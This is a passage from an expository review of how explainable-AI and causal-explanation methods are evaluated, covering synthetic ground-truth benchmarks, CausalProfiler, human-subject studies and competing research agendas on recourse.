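**Errors in the causal graph.** Causal graphs used in practice will probably contain mistakes. Reversed arrows considerably worsened Michiels and colleagues' gene rankings. The tests of LEWIS used only the correct graph, so they couldn't show whether it had the same weakness.

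**Unseen cases.** The evaluator should test an explanation on cases that were not used to produce it. In the network that adds three numbers, one swap of activations was consistent with three hypotheses, and a swap with a new input distinguished between them. Detecting rare errors requires many tests. If an explanation is wrong for one random intervention in a thousand, the chance that n tests all miss the error is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 100 tests and 5 per cent for 3,000.

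### Synthetic data with known effects

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, supply reference effects for three kinds of data. They distinguish two meanings of ground truth, the features that determine the correct label and the features that influence the model's output. These differ whenever the model has learned something other than the true rule. The paper uses the second meaning, so its reference effects are valid even for an inaccurate model.

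Their starting point is FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The reference effect g of a part S is

g = f(x) − f(x without S)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image with a part removed resembles images the model has already seen. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each silhouette into a time series by measuring the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline.

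For tabular data, they generated records with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

and 0 otherwise. The reference effect of a feature is the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one step.

One of their measures, similarity, is the overlap between a method's explanation and the reference. If the reference divides importance as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a method gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the similarity is the sum of the smaller value in each pair, 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect explanation scores 1. For silhouettes and time series, they also report an AUC score, which measures how well a method separates important positions from random ones. Guessing scores about 0.5.

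The table shows the results for seven of the nine methods. DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compares an input with a baseline, and LORE learns a set of rules around one input.

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Tabular data, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
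| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into regions, which separated the bird from the background. That separation is enough for a high AUC, even if the method then assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird.

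Gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is probably due more to the choice of reference than to the quality of the method. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change in a feature, and the reference uses a change of only 0.01. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP instead used zero as the value of a missing feature, which can give very different results. At the point (1, 0.5, 0.5), for example, lowering x2 by 0.01 reduces the sum in the label formula about 45 times as much as lowering x1 by 0.01, because the sine curve is almost flat at x1 = 1. But setting x1 to zero reduces the sum by 0.5, while setting x2 to zero reduces it by only 0.18. The methods that scored about 0.6 may have been good at estimating the effect of setting a feature to zero, which the reference did not measure.

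Removing one part at a time is also known to miss parts that matter when either of two would be enough. If a model can identify a bird from its wings or its tail alone, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so both get a reference effect of zero. A method that correctly credited both parts would therefore be scored lower. The but-for test has the same problem with an applicant who has both a high income and a guarantor.

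### Sampling causal models with known answers

A single synthetic dataset may happen to suit one method. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) built *CausalProfiler* to generate many datasets. It tests methods that estimate causal effects rather than explanation methods, but causal Shapley values and recourse both depend on such estimates.

The user of CausalProfiler first specifies what kinds of causal model, question and data to include, such as graphs of 15 to 20 variables with linear equations. CausalProfiler then draws a random graph and equations and generates records from them. It also draws questions about interventions or counterfactuals and calculates the true answers by simulating the equations. Because the true graph is known, the user can give a method a wrong or incomplete graph and measure how much worse it does.

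Panayiotou and colleagues used it to compare four methods based on neural networks. For each setting, they drew 500 causal models and asked five questions about average treatment effects in each model. The table gives the mean squared errors. The first two settings had 15 to 20 variables and 1,000 records, and the last two had 20 to 25 variables.

| Method | Linear equations | Neural-network equations | Larger graphs, 1,000 records | Larger graphs, 50 records |
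|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.078 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

DCM had the lowest average error with linear equations and the highest with neural-network equations. Despite its low average with linear equations, it made a few very large mistakes on them, the worst with a squared error of 34. VACA had the lowest error in two of the other settings but returned no answer in 53 per cent of the linear cases. A researcher who tested only one kind of equation could have recommended the wrong method for the other.

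The comparison doesn't include a trivial baseline, such as always answering zero, so it is hard to tell whether an error of 0.009 reflects a good estimate or just small effects. The sampling is also uneven. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently flexible equations for discrete variables, every dataset in the specified class has some chance of appearing, but some kinds, such as linear models, are very unlikely unless the user asks for them.

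With some extra work, CausalProfiler could also test explanation methods. A researcher could train a model f on the generated records and calculate two reference effects for each feature, one for editing the feature in the record and one for intervening on it in the simulated world. Comparing each method's output with both effects would show which one the method estimates.

### Does success on synthetic data carry over?

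Neither tool shows how well a method will work on a real model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that results on synthetic data should complement, not replace, tests in real applications. Their image model was also trained on birds with missing parts, whereas a hospital's model was probably never trained on scans with an organ removed. A method that does well on the bird model may therefore do worse on the hospital's.

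In MIB, exact patching ranked last on the known circuit but first on GPT-2 Small. This shows that a method's rank in one test may not predict its rank in another. It doesn't prove that synthetic tests mislead, because the two tests measured different things.

Panayiotou and colleagues suggest choosing synthetic models that resemble the real application. At present, people have to choose them by hand, and many different models can fit the same real data. The bank's records could mean that training raises income or that income pays for training, so the bank would have to test its method on models of both. If the method worked in only one case, the bank would need more evidence before giving anyone advice.

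A failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success. If a method gives the wrong answer in a simple system that meets all its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it in a more complicated one. A success shows only that the method can work under those conditions.

### Tests with people

Even a correct explanation is of little use if people misunderstand it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that only 0.7 per cent of papers on explainable AI had tested an explanation method on people. They found 18,254 papers on the subject in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of the 253 reported one.

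The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The second list didn't include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". It would also have missed a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11 per cent of papers from three machine-learning conferences claimed to include a user study. An earlier review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations found user tests in 21 per cent. These are still small minorities, and the tests are often weak. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

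Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability*. They showed 127 people an imaginary app that predicts whether someone has drunk too much alcohol to drive legally. The app uses five facts: the person's weight and gender, the amount of alcohol, the time spent drinking, and whether the person's stomach is full. Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer with one of three messages:

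- The counterfactual group learned what change would have reversed the answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four.
- The causal group learned which fact was responsible, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units.
- The control group learned only that John was over the limit.

Participants then made 40 more predictions without feedback and rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. The table shows each group's accuracy over both phases and its average total ratings.

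| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ significantly from either other group's. Yet people given counterfactual explanations were clearly more satisfied with them than people given causal ones, and trusted the app more. Ratings alone would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of counterfactual explanations.

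The result doesn't show that people dislike causal methods. On the interventionist account, both kinds of message are causal explanations of the app's answer. The counterfactual message also contained more information, because it gave a value on the other side of the limit.

Between the first 40 predictions and the last 40, participants in all groups got better at questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not at questions about weight, time or units of alcohol. This matters for recourse because advice to applicants often involves quantities such as income.

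The experiment also can't show whether people mistake an explanation of a model for a fact about the world. The app used a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol, so what participants learned about the app was also roughly true of alcohol. To test for the mistake, researchers would need a model that is wrong about the world, such as the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. They could ask participants what the model would predict for a patient without asthma, and then whether asthma protects people from pneumonia. Anyone who said yes because of the explanation would have made the mistake.

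The existing evidence is less direct. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rule-based explanations felt they understood the app better but were no better at predicting the right dose. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood and misused. Both findings show that people can trust explanations too much, but neither measures how often people mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world.

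Expert opinion cannot replace these tests. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44 per cent of respondents had checked explanations against expert knowledge, 35 per cent had used quantitative measures and 12 per cent had run a user study. A doctor who checked the pneumonia model's explanation against medical knowledge might reject it, even though the fault was in the model.

### Two research agendas

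Karimi and Moshkovitz et al. agree that researchers have produced too many methods without saying what would count as success, but they disagree about what to do next.

Karimi wants better ways to discover concepts and the causal relations between them. Concept discovery would find variables that people understand, including ones nobody has named. Relation discovery would infer which variables affect which. Since a complete causal model is rarely available, Karimi recommends approximate ones that users improve through feedback.

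Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give definitions, required properties, evaluations and applications priority over ad-hoc new methods, although they don't call for a pause in developing methods. They offer a checklist for papers:

| Item | What a paper should have | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise objective | Circular or undefined goals |
| Falsifiable claims | Claims that an experiment could refute | Axioms without evidence |
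| Faithfulness | A test that fits the objective | Pictures offered as proof |
| Application | A specific real-world use | Vague claims, such as that a method "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Tests with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic measures |

They acknowledge that a single paper may not satisfy every item. The checklist would have prevented several of the problems in earlier tests, but it has no separate items for random controls, mistakes in a causal graph or unseen cases, so a paper could pass it without addressing them.

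The two agendas conflict over the nearest altered record, a kind of explanation proposed by Wachter and colleagues. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite such explanations as clearly defined, because the smallest change that reverses a decision is a precise goal. Karimi criticises them for assuming that people can change each feature separately. Both are right, because an altered record can answer a question about f exactly and still be poor advice, so a precise definition doesn't guarantee that a method answers the user's question.

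They also differ over what makes an explanation good. For Karimi, the true causal model determines whether an answer is correct, and the user's needs determine how much detail to give. Moshkovitz and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps with the user's task. They don't always require faithfulness, for instance when someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Usefulness is risky as the only standard, because an unfaithful explanation could help with the cases in a study and fail on others. A sound test would measure faithfulness and usefulness separately.

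Some researchers object that useful theory may emerge from trying out many methods, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, which explanation lacks. That reply is weaker for texts and neural networks now that the benchmarks CEBaB, LIBERTy and MIB exist, although a method that scores higher on one may not score higher on another. The reply remains strong for recourse, where researchers still can't compare the advice with what would have happened to the same person otherwise.

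For questions about the model f, the agenda of Moshkovitz and colleagues seems the better place to start, because researchers can already experiment on f and mostly need to decide what to measure. For advice to people, Karimi is right that someone has to learn how the world works. But better algorithms for causal discovery may not be enough because, as Karimi acknowledges, several causal graphs can fit the same records. Feedback from users can also introduce mistakes. For example, an analyst who believes that income pays for training might reverse a correct arrow from training to income.

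The bank could learn more from an experiment. It could offer a free year of training to a random half of the applicants it refused, then later compare the incomes of the two halves to estimate how much the offer raised income on average. It could also randomly give applicants different kinds of advice and compare how many in each group later qualified for a loan. Both experiments would test the advice on real people without requiring the bank to know the true causal graph, though neither would show how a particular applicant would have fared otherwise.
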